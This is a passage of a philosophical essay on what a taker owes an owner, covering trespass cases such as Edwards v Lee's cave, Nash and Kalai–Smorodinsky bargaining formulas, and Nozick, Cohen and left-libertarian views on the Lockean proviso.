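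Edwards had a strong case that Lee had lost nothing. Lee's part of the cave was about 360 feet underground, and the only way into it was through Edwards's entrance, so Lee could not use it or rent it to anyone else. The tourists had not damaged it. If Lee could claim only for a financial loss, he would get a token sum.

The court found that Edwards had trespassed knowingly, and held that a wrongdoer should not profit from the wrong. A survey showed that tourists walked through 6,449.88 feet of cave, of which 2,048.60 feet were Lee's. Twelve of the thirty-one advertised sights were also on Lee's side, as was nearly all of an underground river that several witnesses considered one of the main attractions. The court therefore awarded a third of the net profits from showing the cave, but nothing from the hotel. Based on the figures in the opinion, that third came to roughly $23,600 from 1925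 to the middle of 1930, before interest.

The court decided that a third of the profit came from Lee's part of the cave, and it awarded Lee all of that third. The result could also be described as a bargain that gave Lee a third and Edwards two thirds, but the court did not reason that way. If a third was the right proportion, Lee received the whole gain from the use of his property, and Edwards kept only the gain from his own. A real negotiation might well have given Lee less, since his part was useless to him without Edwards's entrance.

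Measuring feet of cave is also only one way to decide what Lee's property contributed. Edwards could still have shown about two thirds of the cave without Lee's part, but he might have lost more than a third of his visitors if they came mainly for the river. Nobody would have paid to see any of the cave without Edwards's entrance. Each owner could therefore claim that more of the profit depended on his land than the court assigned to it, and the two claims would add up to more than the total profit.

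The Kentucky court and the UK Supreme Court explain similar awards differently. Lord Reed says that a person who uses another's property causes a loss, because the owner could have charged for the use. The Kentucky Court of Appeals accepted that Lee might have suffered "no tangible loss other than the violation of a right", and based the award on Edwards's gain. It treated ordinary rent as a convenient way to estimate the part of a trespasser's profit that comes from the land. The difference matters when the profit is more than any reasonable price. If Edwards would have paid Lee $10,000 for permission, Lord Reed's reasoning supports $10,000, while the Kentucky reasoning supports the whole third.

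English courts rarely order full disgorgement for a broken contract. The leading exception is *Attorney General v Blake* (2001), about a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison to Moscow and published a memoir. The government had lost no money and the information was no longer secret, but Blake had promised never to reveal it. The judges awarded the government whatever his publisher still owed him, but stressed that such orders were suitable only in exceptional cases.

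### Permitted and forbidden crossings

These cases suggest that restoration is right for crossings that the law permits, and a share of the gain for those it forbids. Lord Shaw seems to have had a similar distinction in mind, since he thought the law should award a price or hire for an invasion of property "unless such abstraction or invasion were to be sanctioned by law". An English appeal reported by the property magazine Estates Gazette supports this view. The court held that when a public body carries out works under statutory powers, the landowner cannot claim the damages that would be due if the body had no such powers. Earlier cases under the statute had looked only at the loss in the value of the land. A private developer could therefore have to pay part of its profit for the same building work for which a public body would pay only that loss.

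But there are exceptions on both sides. Around the time of *Wrotham Park*, an English tribunal lawfully removed a restriction on building in the London borough of Sutton. According to Estates Gazette, it set the compensation by splitting the development value equally between the parties, and an appeal court saw nothing wrong with this. The court added that the council had lost some amenity that called for compensation, so the equal split may have been a way to value that loss. Still, a developer who had permission paid half of the development value, while the developers in *Wrotham Park*, who had none, paid 5 per cent of their profit.

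In another English case reported in Estates Gazette, a defendant broke promises about the use of land, and the plaintiffs received only token damages. The judge said they were really asking for a share of the defendant's profit, and that a court should look only at their loss. The rivals in *One Step* also did something they had promised not to do, but they owed only what the company had lost.

New Hampshire's mill act reverses the pattern. In *Ash v. Cummings* (1872), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a mill owner who had not yet paid under the act could still face an ordinary lawsuit for flooding, in which a jury would assess damages without the act's extra 50 per cent, as if the act did not exist. The mill owner therefore paid the premium only for lawful flooding. The lawful payment bought more, since it also settled every future claim, but the premium is still hard to treat as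 a penalty for doing wrong.

A different explanation fits most of the English cases better. Courts award a price when the owner had a right that they could have sold. The owner of an estate can sell permission to build, so a developer who builds without it owes the price of that permission. A landowner whose field lies in the path of a public road has no permission to sell, because a statute has taken away the power to refuse. The law therefore fits the lost-veto argument fairly well, but this does not show that the statute was right to take the power away without giving the landowner something for it.

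*Ash v. Cummings* also shows a problem with inferring what a crosser must pay from the fact that the crossing is permitted. The court read the act to mean that a mill owner gained the right to flood only by paying or offering the full amount, including the extra 50 per cent. A legislature that permits a crossing must still set the payment, and the permission doesn't determine whether that should be the owner's loss, one and a half times the loss, or a third of the profit.

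Legal rules also serve purposes that have little to do with what the owner deserves. If trespassers owed only what an honest buyer would have paid, they would have little reason to ask first, so a court may order disgorgement to discourage trespassing. This would explain why Edwards should lose the profit, but a fine would discourage him just as well. Governments also want to keep land cheap, and judges prefer measures that they can apply without a long inquiry into accounts. Judges also usually decide only what the parties ask them to decide, as in the dock case.

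The cases are more useful as tests of moral judgement. Most people would agree that the rider should pay for the horse, which is good evidence against the view that a taker never owes more than the owner's financial loss. It is much weaker evidence about large surpluses, because the hire of a horse is a small and familiar sum. Lee's cave is closer to the strip of land, and the court seems right that Edwards should not keep all the profits. But many people who agree would probably have been just as satisfied if the court had awarded a quarter or half of them.

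## How large would a fair share be?

Someone who thinks an owner should get part of the taker's gain needs a way to decide how large a part. Nozick took the variety of models for arbitrating between two bargainers as a sign that nobody had one. Those models do give definite prices for the strip of land and also work for much larger gains, but the prices depend on how much each side wants the gain and on what each may do if the talks fail.

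### Competition and the next best option

The simplest proposal is to give the owner whatever a sale would have brought, but that amount depends on competition and may include almost none of the gain. If ten strips would suit the builder equally well, and each owner would accept $100,000, the owners would undercut one another until market compensation was about the same as full compensation. Two builders competing for a single strip would push the price up towards $1,000,000.

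Most cases lie between these. Suppose the builder's only alternative is another strip that would cost $250,000. The builder won't pay the first owner more than that, so the two can bargain only over the $150,000 between $100,000 and $250,000. The surplus they divide comes from the builder's gain from this strip over the next best option, not the whole gain from having a strip. The owner's alternatives also narrow the range. If a second builder would pay $700,000, the owner has no reason to accept less from the first, and they bargain over the remaining $300,000.

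As Nozick noticed, offers from other buyers can also raise full compensation. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, discusses Eve, a farmer whose crops another person takes. Torek argues that whatever Eve could have got by trading with other people is part of the use she intended for the crops, so full compensation already covers it. An owner who was about to sell to the second builder for $700,000 has lost $700,000, whatever the first builder gains. The choice between full and market compensation therefore matters most when the taker would have paid more than anyone else.

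The effect of competition may seem unfair to the owner of one of the ten strips. The builder could have done without any one strip, but not if all ten had been unavailable. If the owners had agreed to sell only as a group, they could have demanded a large part of the $900,000, even though their land would have been no more useful. So someone who thinks a fair share should reflect what the land contributes has to decide whether to consider the owners one at a time or together, and the market price does not settle that.

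### Two formulas

The best-known formula for dividing a surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It starts from the no-deal point, which is what each side has if they reach no agreement. For the strip, the owner keeps land worth $100,000 and the builder keeps the money. The Nash solution is the bargain that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal point. If both sides value each extra dollar equally, so that their gains are simply sums of money, the price p should maximise:

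(p − 100,000) × (1,000,000 − p)

At a price of $400,000, the product is 300,000 × 600,000, or 180 billion. The slope of the product is 1,100,000 − 2p, which is zero at p = $550,000. Each side then gains $450,000, and the product reaches its maximum of 202.5 billion.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash showed that no other solution meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* lists:

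- **Pareto optimality:** the parties leave no bargain unused that would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** the result does not depend on the units or the zero point that we use to measure each side's utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing bargains that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

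Utility here is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, judged by the gambles they would accept.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Howard Raiffa first proposed in 1953, drops the last condition. It gives each side the same fraction of the most that side could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The owner and the builder could each gain at most $900,000. A payment of $550,000 gives each of them half of that, so the two formulas give the same result.

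The two formulas give different prices if the law forbids land prices above $600,000. Nash's price remains $550,000, because the law rules out only prices that his formula had not selected. But the owner's greatest possible gain is now $500,000, while the builder's is still $900,000. The other formula, which gives each side the same share of its greatest possible gain, now sets a price of about $421,000, at which each side gets about 64 per cent. It is hard to say which price is fairer. The law still allows $550,000, which is a reason to keep that price, but it reduces what the owner could reasonably have hoped for, which is a reason to lower it.

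In Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986), each bargainer begins by claiming as much as possible and then concedes some of it to reach agreement. The owner would claim a price of $1,000,000 and the builder a price of $100,000. If they settled on $400,000, the owner would have conceded two thirds of the gain claimed and the builder one third. Gauthier's principle of "minimax relative concession" makes the largest fraction that anyone concedes as small as possible, which here happens when both concede half. For two parties, the principle always agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Gauthier showed that the two can differ for three or more.

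Philosophers have been comparing formulas like these since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite gave a lecture about two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who disturb each other if they play at the same time and so have to divide up the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) identifies the lecture as the first formal use of game theory by a professional philosopher on a problem of ethics. The Nash solution gives Luke only one evening in fourteen, while a rule that equalises weighted gains gives him seven in twenty-three, by the encyclopedia's calculation. The formulas agree about the strip because it is an unusually simple case.

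The number of parties also affects the shares. The railway that needed ten strips in a row had a surplus of $1,000,000. If all eleven parties bargain together and value money linearly, both formulas divide the surplus equally, so the ten owners get about $909,000 in total and the railway gets about $91,000. If the owners instead appoint one agent, counted as a single party, to bargain for them, they get only $500,000. But ten owners whose strips are perfect substitutes get none of the surplus if they compete. If owners deserve ten elevenths of the surplus because each can block it, hiring an agent can hardly reduce what they deserve to half. The formulas take the list of parties as given, so anyone who uses them to find a fair share needs a separate reason for how they count the parties.

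### The side that is easier to satisfy

An extra dollar usually matters less to people the more they gain. Suppose the builder is a large company that values each dollar equally, but the owner is a farmer who values a gain in proportion to its square root, so quadrupling the gain only doubles its value. The farmer would be as happy with $225,000 for certain as with an even chance of gaining $900,000 or nothing.

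The Nash solution now maximises √g × (900,000 − g). The slope is zero when 900,000 − g = 2g, which makes g $300,000 and the price $400,000. At that price, another $3,000 would increase the value of the farmer's gain by half a per cent and reduce the company's gain by half a per cent. In general, the Nash solution gives one side more money as long as the value of that side's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. Another dollar adds only a small percentage for someone who is already fairly satisfied, so they end up with less.

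The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the farmer more. If t = √(g/900,000), the solution requires t = 1 − t², so t is about 0.618 and the farmer's gain, g, is about $344,000. The price is then about $444,000, and the farmer's gain is still less than half of the surplus.

This is a believable prediction of what the two would agree on, since a farmer who badly wants the first $100,000 of profit may not risk losing it by holding out for more. It is much less attractive as an account of fairness. The farmer may care less about additional dollars because the first few will pay off a debt, while a rich owner who valued every dollar equally would get $550,000 for the same land.

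### A gain of 10³⁰ times the holding

The shape of a person's utility function matters far more when the surplus is enormous. Suppose a holder owns resources x₀, and a deal that uses them would create R = 10³⁰x₀. The holder ends up with x and the taker with R − x. The taker values resources linearly and gets nothing without a deal. If the holder also valued resources linearly, both formulas would give each side about half of R.

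Suppose instead that the holder's utility is ln(x/x₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero at the no-deal point, and every doubling of the holder's resources adds the same amount. The Nash solution maximises:

ln(x/x₀) × (R − x)

Setting the slope to zero gives (R − x)/x = ln(x/x₀). If s is the holder's share, x/R, then x/x₀ is s × 10³⁰. Since ln(10³⁰) is about 69.08, the condition becomes:

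1/s − 1 = 69.08 + ln s

The solution is s ≈ 0.0152, so the holder gets about 1.5 per cent of R.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the holder's greatest possible gain is ln(R/x₀), or 69.08, and the taker's is almost exactly R. Giving both sides the same fraction requires:

(69.08 + ln s)/69.08 = 1 − s

This simplifies to ln s = −69.08s, so s ≈ 0.0449. The holder gets about 4.5 per cent of R, and each side gets about 95.5 per cent of the most it could have gained.

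Now suppose the holder's utility is 1 − x₀/x. This also starts at zero, but it can never exceed one. Doubling the original holding provides half of all the benefit that resources could ever bring, and multiplying it by ten provides 90 per cent. The Nash solution maximises:

(1 − x₀/x) × (R − x) = R + x₀ − x − x₀R/x

The slope is −1 + x₀R/x², which is zero when x = √(x₀R). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires:

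(1 − x₀/x)/(1 − x₀/R) = (R − x)/(R − x₀)

Multiplying out gives R(x − x₀) = x(R − x), so x² = x₀R, which is the same answer. The holder gets 10¹⁵ times the original holding, but this is only 10⁻¹⁵ of the total.

The holder with bounded utility has no obvious complaint about such a small fraction, because it brings them within one part in 10¹⁵ of the greatest gain they could have. Restoration would give them none of that gain, so a tiny percentage of an enormous surplus can be very different from no share at all. The 0.01 per cent of resources that Shulman and Bostrom consider leaving to humans lies between the bounded and the logarithmic results.

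The two utility functions are nearly the same for ordinary sums. A 10 per cent increase in resources is worth about 0.095 on the logarithmic scale and about 0.091 on the bounded one. We could observe a person's choices about jobs, insurance and houses for years without being sure which function fits better. Yet the logarithmic holder's Nash share is about 15 trillion times as large as the bounded holder's. The size of the share depends on how the holder values quantities that nobody has ever owned, so it would be unwise to trust either percentage as a measure of fairness.

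Nash's condition of scale invariance creates another problem. Suppose every unit of resources gave the taker a million times as much well-being as before. The bargain would not change, because the condition makes it independent of the scale of each party's utility. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would now give the taker more. An egalitarian might give the taker less, because the taker would need fewer resources to be equally well off.

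The rule that equalises gains does compare well-being between the parties. Suppose a taker gets one unit of well-being from every x₀ of resources, and the holder's logarithmic utility measures well-being in the same units. The holder can gain at most about 69 units, so the gains are equal when the taker has about 69x₀ and the holder has the rest. Under this rule, a taker who is very good at turning resources into well-being receives hardly any for that reason. The rule avoids Nash's indifference to how much each side benefits, but it requires comparisons of well-being that are very hard to make, and it wastes nearly all of the taker's ability to benefit.

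### What may happen if there is no deal

All these results depend on what each side would have without an agreement. Suppose the taker threatens to destroy all but a millionth of the holder's property unless the holder accepts a deal. Or suppose the taker makes no threats but could create 99 per cent of R without the holder's help. The holder's share would change as follows:

| Situation | Logarithmic utility, Nash | Logarithmic utility, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Bounded utility, both formulas |
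|---|---|---|---|
| No threats, and no gain without the holder | 1.5% of R | 4.5% of R | 10¹⁵ × x₀ |
| Threat to destroy all but a millionth of x₀ | 1.3% of R | 3.9% of R | 10¹² × x₀ |
| Taker could get 99% of R elsewhere | 0.016% of R | 0.047% of R | 10¹⁴ × x₀ |

The threat lowers the bounded holder's share by a factor of a thousand. A taker who would actually carry it out gets a better bargain, even though no force is used. Calling that result fair would be perverse, so anyone using the formulas to find a fair share has to exclude threats of force from the no-deal point. The last row is different because having an alternative does not wrong the holder. The alternative brings the effect of competition into the formulas.

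Gauthier argues for this exclusion in chapter VII of his book. One of his targets is the economist James Buchanan, who imagined two people, each receiving a fixed amount of a single scarce good. Each can spend effort taking the other's portion or defending their own. Buchanan starts the bargaining from the resulting distribution, which favours whoever is better at taking and defending. In Torek's account, Gauthier replies that going back to fighting would benefit neither side, so the threat to do so is empty, and that rewarding successful predators would encourage people to prey on one another before they bargain. Gauthier also rejects starting from the "threat point", where each side carries out its most effective threat.

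*Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes a similar point from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". But excluding force does not by itself settle what each side is entitled to bargain with. Torek asks why a person should have any special claim to whatever happens to bounce off their head. In Buchanan's example, calling it predation to pick up what fell on somebody else assumes that the person it fell on already had such a claim.

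Excluding force does not remove every inequality either. Gauthier supposes that an ideally rational self represents each person in the bargaining, so nobody does better by being a more skilful negotiator. Lehning finds this "particular ad hoc", because Gauthier lets people's other natural abilities affect what they get. The farmer who needs the first few dollars most is at a similar disadvantage. The Nash solution gives the farmer $150,000 less than it would give a rich owner, even though no one has threatened the farmer, who may be an excellent negotiator.

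### A formula cannot supply the veto

Both formulas assume that neither side gains unless the other agrees. If the law lets the builder take the strip for $100,000, the builder gains $900,000 without a deal, and the owner has $100,000. No agreement can then make one side better off without making the other worse off, so both formulas set the price at $100,000. It would therefore be circular to use the Nash solution to prove that a builder who takes land owes more than restoration, because it gives a price of $550,000 only on the assumption that the builder needed permission.

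The case of the hiker in the blizzard shows why the no-deal point must reflect what each side has a right to do. If both sides valued money linearly and we set the no-deal point as though the cabin's owner could rightly have refused, the hiker would owe $100,400 under the Nash solution for $800 of damage. Once we set the no-deal point so that the hiker may shelter and pay for the damage, the hiker owes only $800.

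Gauthier's theory requires full compensation in some cases and market compensation in others. His version of the Lockean proviso, which he adapts from Nozick, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than that person could have expected to be in their absence. Suppose I grow vegetables on land that nobody owns, and you take them but pay enough to make up for my work and the use I had planned. I am as well off as if you had never appeared, so you have respected the proviso. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier concludes that I have a right to full compensation for my vegetables but "not a right to those fruits and so to market compensation".

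Market compensation enters the theory later, when people claim exclusive rights to land. Eve's family lives on an island that everyone uses in common. Gauthier argues that everyone could gain if others kept off one part of the island, so that Eve could farm it more intensively, and she gave up her claim to the rest. Other people would then have to offer Eve an exchange that she voluntarily accepts, instead of taking what she grew and paying full compensation.

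Torek argues that Gauthier's proviso does not support this last step. In his example, a man called Proudhon takes some of Eve's harvest and fully compensates her. Eve is no worse off than she would have been without him, so Proudhon has not violated the proviso, even though Eve might have charged him more in a sale. Torek considers the reply that we should compare Eve's situation with one in which she has exclusive use of the land. He answers that Gauthier's baseline is how Eve would fare without Proudhon, in which case she could not have sold him anything.

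This seems right about the proviso. The comparison that keeps threats out of the bargain also leaves out the extra price that only this taker would have paid. Gauthier can still defend exclusive rights by arguing that they make people more productive. But the owner's claim to a share then depends on the benefits of such a system of property. We would need to ask whether those benefits require paying owners half the surplus or would continue if owners received only a little more than their loss.

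### The split that a court would not presume

American patent law offers a practical test of whether the Nash solution can set a price. When someone infringes a patent, a court usually estimates the royalty that the two sides would have agreed on just before the infringement began. In *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, considered an expert's use of Nash's formula to estimate that royalty. VirnetX owned the patents and was claiming damages from Apple over features that included FaceTime video calls.

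The expert first estimated how much extra profit Apple made because of FaceTime. In one method, the expert used the front-facing camera on Apple's devices as a stand-in for FaceTime. In another, the expert used customer surveys to argue that 18 per cent of sales of Apple's iOS devices would not have happened without FaceTime. The expert then assumed an equal split of the extra profit between the two companies, and adjusted it to 45 per cent for VirnetX and 55 per cent for Apple because Apple would have had more bargaining power in 2009.

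The court rejected this evidence and set aside the damages award, which also rested on other errors. It held that Nash's theorem proves an even split only from certain premises, and that anyone who relies on it must show that those premises fit the facts. The expert had not done so and had barely explained the adjustment. The court compared the method to a rule of thumb it had already rejected, which gave patent owners 25 per cent of the profit from a product. It also worried that a jury told to start from a half might hesitate to move far from it. An earlier trial court had objected to "clothing a fifty-percent assumption in an impenetrable façade of mathematics".

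But the court did praise one part of the approach, dividing only the extra profit from the patented feature. The expert's other method had applied a 1 per cent royalty to the whole price of each device, from $199 for an iPod Touch to $649 for an iPhone 4S. The court pointed out that those prices also covered parts VirnetX had not invented, such as the touchscreen, processor and speaker. Much as with the competing strips of land, people need to know how much of a gain depends on the thing taken before they divide it.

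The court was right to demand evidence about the two companies, because it was asking what those particular companies would have agreed. A philosopher who proposes an even split is making a claim about fairness, so evidence that Apple would have negotiated a larger share would not refute it. The philosopher must still justify treating the parties as symmetric. Symmetry is a convincing condition when two people find a coin together, but a builder who raised the money and took the risks can deny that the parties' positions are interchangeable in every way that matters morally. Nash's proof does not answer that objection, because it assumes that nothing about the parties matters except their utilities and no-deal point.

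The court was more willing to accept evidence from real bargains. It allowed the expert to base the 1 per cent rate on six existing licences, although Apple objected that some were signed years later, when VirnetX was in a stronger position, and that one covered sixty-eight patents at only 0.24 per cent. The jury could decide how much those differences mattered. A court pricing the strip of land could similarly look at what other builders had paid for land they could not do without, but there are no earlier sales to consult for a gain of 10³⁰ times the original holding.

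## Must gains from resources that nobody owned be shared?

The builder owes money for paving someone else's land. If nobody had owned the strip, the builder would have crossed no boundary and would not have had to buy anyone's permission. But other people might have gathered wood there or hoped to claim the land, and a fence would have prevented both. A theory of property therefore has to settle what someone who takes an unowned thing owes the people who can no longer use it.

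John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Nozick doubts that mixing labour with something is enough to make it yours. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. In another of his examples, someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea seems more likely to have lost the juice than to have gained the sea. But Nozick keeps a version of Locke's condition about what is left for others, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso.

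### Leaving others no worse off

Under Nozick's proviso, someone who takes an unowned thing must leave others no worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he adds that someone whose taking would break this rule may still go ahead if they compensate the others enough to keep them from being worse off, and may keep any gain beyond that compensation.

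Taking an unowned thing can leave other people worse off because they can no longer use it or because they can no longer claim it for themselves. Nozick's proviso covers only the loss of use. He thinks that also counting the lost chance to claim might lead to a regress. Suppose Zoe arrives just after someone has claimed the last free plot. If that claim is wrongful because she can no longer claim a plot, then whoever took the second-to-last plot also acted wrongly, because they left the next person with nothing they could rightfully take. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

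The proviso also limits what owners may do after they acquire something. Someone who owns one of several water holes in a desert may not charge whatever they like if all the others dry up. Nozick thinks such cases are rare, because people in a society with private property are generally much better off than they would be if everything were unowned.

G. A. Cohen (1986), a Marxist philosopher, tests the proviso on a world of two people. He uses letters for the quantities, which are replaced here with names and numbers for clarity. Anna and Ben each get 100 bushels of wheat a year from land that both may use. Anna then claims all the land and offers Ben 100 bushels a year to work for her. Ben accepts because he has no other way to live. Anna is a good organiser, and by dividing up the work she raises the total harvest from 200 bushels to 400, of which she keeps 300.

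If we count only wheat, Ben is as well off as he would have been on open land. Anna has therefore satisfied the proviso and keeps the whole surplus of 200 bushels. Cohen points out that Ben may hate taking orders from Anna, and that libertarians ought to care about this, but leaves it out of the rest of his argument.

This result seems to conflict with chapter 4, where Nozick calls it unfair to let one side of an exchange keep all the gains. Unlike the builder, Anna does not have to ask first, even if Ben is standing next to her when she puts up the fence.

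The two chapters are consistent if the strip owner's complaint against the builder depends on a right that Ben lacks. Ben had a liberty to use the land, which means only that he did no wrong by using it. He had no right to keep Anna off, so he could not sell her permission to use it. Anna could not have bought the land from anyone else either.

### What Ben could have done with the land

Cohen's objection is that Nozick considers only one alternative to Anna's taking the land, which is that nobody takes it. Ben could have taken it himself, and the result would have depended on how good an organiser he was:

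| What happens | Anna's wheat | Ben's wheat |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays open to both | 100 | 100 |
| Anna takes it | 300 | 100 |
| Ben takes it and organises as well as Anna | 100 | 300 |
| Ben takes it and organises much better | 310 | 400 |
| Ben takes it and cannot organise | 100 | 100 |

Only the first two rows matter under Nozick's proviso. Cohen asks why Ben should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". Ben may have left the land open out of consideration for Anna, in which case she profits from being more ruthless. If Ben is a much better organiser, Anna is still allowed to keep him from taking over the land, even though both would have more wheat if he did.

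Cohen also imagines that only Ben knows how to organise the work. Anna claims the land, tells Ben to design the division of labour, and pays him the same 100 bushels. Ben is responsible for the entire increase in the harvest. Anna contributes only her claim to the land, but she satisfies the proviso and keeps the 200 bushels.

These cases are good evidence that the proviso is too weak, but they do not show how much Anna should pay. If Ben is as good an organiser as she is, he would have had 300 bushels by taking the land first. But Anna can say the same about herself, and a harvest of 400 cannot give them 300 each. It is more workable to compensate Ben for the lost chance of being first. If each of them was equally likely to take the land, Ben had an even chance of 300 bushels or 100, an average of 200, so Anna would owe him half the surplus.

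Nozick's regress does not rule this out. In a footnote, Cohen observes that the stricter proviso, as Nozick words it, is satisfied if something else makes up for the lost opportunity. The person who takes the last plot could therefore pay Zoe, and the regress would not start.

If Ben cannot organise, he loses nothing when Anna takes the land first. Cohen thinks Ben would still have a complaint if they had jointly owned the land from the start. If you and I own a house together, I may not wall off a third of it against your will, even if the part I leave you is worth more than your share of the whole was. As a joint owner, Ben could refuse to let Anna take the land, and then bargain for part of the gain. If both value wheat linearly, the Nash bargaining solution gives each 200 bushels.

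Cohen concludes that Nozick has to assume the world was "up for grabs" and that he never defends this assumption. Cohen's *Nozick on Appropriation* asks more bluntly why the original privatization of land was not a theft of what people should have held in common.

### Did Ben have anything to sell?

A libertarian can answer that nobody yet had a right over the land, so Anna owed nothing for taking it. *Embodiment and Self-Ownership* (Russell 2010) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that "we do not primordially own the world". If that is right, Ben never had a veto over Anna's taking the land, so he cannot now claim payment for giving one up.

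The answer also puts some of the burden of proof on Cohen. If Nozick has to explain how one person can come to own unclaimed land, others have to explain how two people, or eight billion, could already own it together. Joint ownership is also unattractive because, if every use of land required everyone's consent, Ben could not pick an apple or even stand anywhere unless Anna agreed. Russell considers joint ownership of the world inconsistent with self-ownership, and says most writers on the subject do too.

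I think this answer defeats the claim that Ben owned half the land, but it does not show that Anna may keep the whole gain. Before she put up the fence, Ben was free to go on growing wheat wherever he liked. If her plan required having the land to herself, she would have had to offer him something to stay away. When she claimed the land, she gave him a duty to keep off it that he had not agreed to. Nozick thinks losing this liberty can call for compensation, so he can hardly say Ben had nothing at stake.

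Ben also owns his labour. In Cohen's example, he accepts 100 bushels because he would otherwise starve, but Anna would violate the proviso if she took the land and let him starve. If the proviso guarantees Ben the equivalent of his old position whether or not he works for her, he can turn down the job and hold out for a better wage. Working for pay is a productive exchange, so by Nozick's account they may bargain over what it produces. Anna is sure of keeping the whole surplus only if she can produce it without Ben.

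### Shares for everyone

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne’s Response to “Mack on Locke on Property”*, argues that no human made these resources and sees little reason not to share their benefits equally. He adds that Nozick's side and his own both allow people to take natural resources if they pay suitable compensation, so they disagree only about the amount.

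On most versions of the view, Ben gets a payment but no veto. Vallentyne and colleagues describe two rules of this kind. The first, which is close to Hillel Steiner's, requires anyone who claims a resource to pay the other members of society their equal shares of its competitive value, meaning what the rights would fetch in a market. The second, which is close to Michael Otsuka's, lets people take only as much as leaves everyone an equally valuable opportunity for a good life.

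Suppose that Anna and Ben are equally good organisers and, under Steiner's rule, bid for the land and divide the winner's payment equally. The winner will produce 400 bushels and pay the other a wage of 100. At a price of 200 bushels, the winner has 300 − 200 + 100 = 200, and the loser has 100 + 100 = 200. Neither has any reason to bid more, so Ben gets half the surplus.

Nozick asked why a person who improves an object should own all of it instead of just the added value. His answer was that nobody had devised a workable way to separate that value from the rest. Vallentyne sees no difficulty in principle, because the taker can own the whole object and keep the profit from any improvements while paying what the rights to the unimproved resource would sell for, perhaps as a regular rent.

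Otsuka's rule can require a larger payment. If Ben has an illness that means he needs twice as much wheat as Anna to live equally well, he should get about 267 of the 400 bushels. Arneson (2010) objects in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership* that this rule lets people take less the more able they are. He thinks this comes too close to discriminating against able people for their natural abilities, and can leave them with too little real freedom for the view to count as libertarian.

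### How large is the share?

In *Left-Libertarianism*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004) argues that the left-libertarian demand for a share does not determine how large that share should be. She writes that the proviso "lacks any determinate operational implications". She first considers which resources count. Steiner's early work covered land and other natural materials, but he later added the genetic information in living things. Philippe Van Parijs suggests including all external means that affect people's ability to pursue a good life, whether natural or produced, and even a work ethic that people inherit from their culture.

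The amount of income at stake depends greatly on which resources count as shared. Nozick cites David Friedman's suggestion that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5 per cent of US national income. If markets, technology and other people's demand also count, nearly all income depends on shared resources.

Fried also shows that left-libertarians disagree about how much of a resource's value to share. Some would let society charge what it could have obtained as the resource's collective owner. As the only seller, society could charge up to the full benefit the user gets. Suppose Ben cannot organise and has no way to rent the land to anyone who can. He would not bid against Anna, so the competitive price would be zero and he would get no extra wheat. A single seller could charge Anna up to 200 bushels, and Ben's half would be 100. Fried objects that charging talented people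 more for the same land is a strained reading of the idea that everyone has an equal share.

Vallentyne and colleagues reply that left-libertarianism is a family of theories, and no less unified than egalitarianism or liberalism. Fried (2005), in *Left-libertarianism, once more*, was not persuaded, and repeated that many of these theories are thinly disguised versions of ordinary egalitarianism. The reply is a fair defence of the name, but Anna cannot use it to work out what she owes. Still, uncertainty about the right share is no more a reason to set it at zero here than it was in the builder's case.

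In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, Fabian Wendt defends a position between Nozick's and the left-libertarians'. He argues that private property is justified because people need secure resources to pursue their projects. A system of property should therefore ensure that everyone has enough to do so, if this is possible without defeating the purpose of property. If Ben needs 130 bushels, the system should ensure he gets 130, whether the surplus is 200 bushels or two million.

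Wendt's condition applies to the system as a whole, so Anna need not be the one who pays. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* contends that his argument fails as it stands. One possible doubt is that the importance of people's projects may give others a reason to help them without making that help a condition of owning property.

### Settling an empty territory

Suppose a hundred people sail to a distant island that nobody has ever used, while the other nine hundred people in their society stay at home and keep everything they had. The settlers gain $50 million a year from the island, and the unimproved land would rent for $10 million a year.

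Under Nozick's proviso, the settlers owe nothing at first. In one of his examples, someone finds a new medicine in an out-of-the-way place and takes the whole supply. This does not make others worse off, because without the finder they would not have had the medicine. But Nozick adds that as time passes, it becomes more likely that others would have found it, which might justify limiting the finder's right to bequeath it. The settlers' grandchildren might likewise owe something if people from home would have reached the island by then. Nozick also holds that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked person off it, so the settlers could not treat people fleeing a disaster at home as mere trespassers. Libertarians who reject any proviso would impose none of these limits.

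Cohen can still ask why the first to arrive should get everything, especially if others could have made the voyage. But his objection is weaker here than in the case of Anna's farm. Ben had to stop using land and work for someone else, whereas the people at home give up no use of the island and supply none of the labour. They can claim a share only if they owned part of the island before anyone went there.

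Left-libertarians think they did, in the sense that matters. Vallentyne and colleagues apply their principle to the whole world, because territories are themselves natural resources. Under Steiner's rule, the $10 million would give each of the thousand people $10,000 a year, with $9 million going to the nine hundred at home. But if equally good islands were plentiful, nobody would pay rent for this one, and the settlers would owe nothing even under Steiner's rule. A society that could charge as the only seller might demand up to $50 million. Under Otsuka's rule, the payment would depend on how much better the settlers' opportunities were than those of the people at home. Wendt would ask only whether everyone had enough to pursue their projects.

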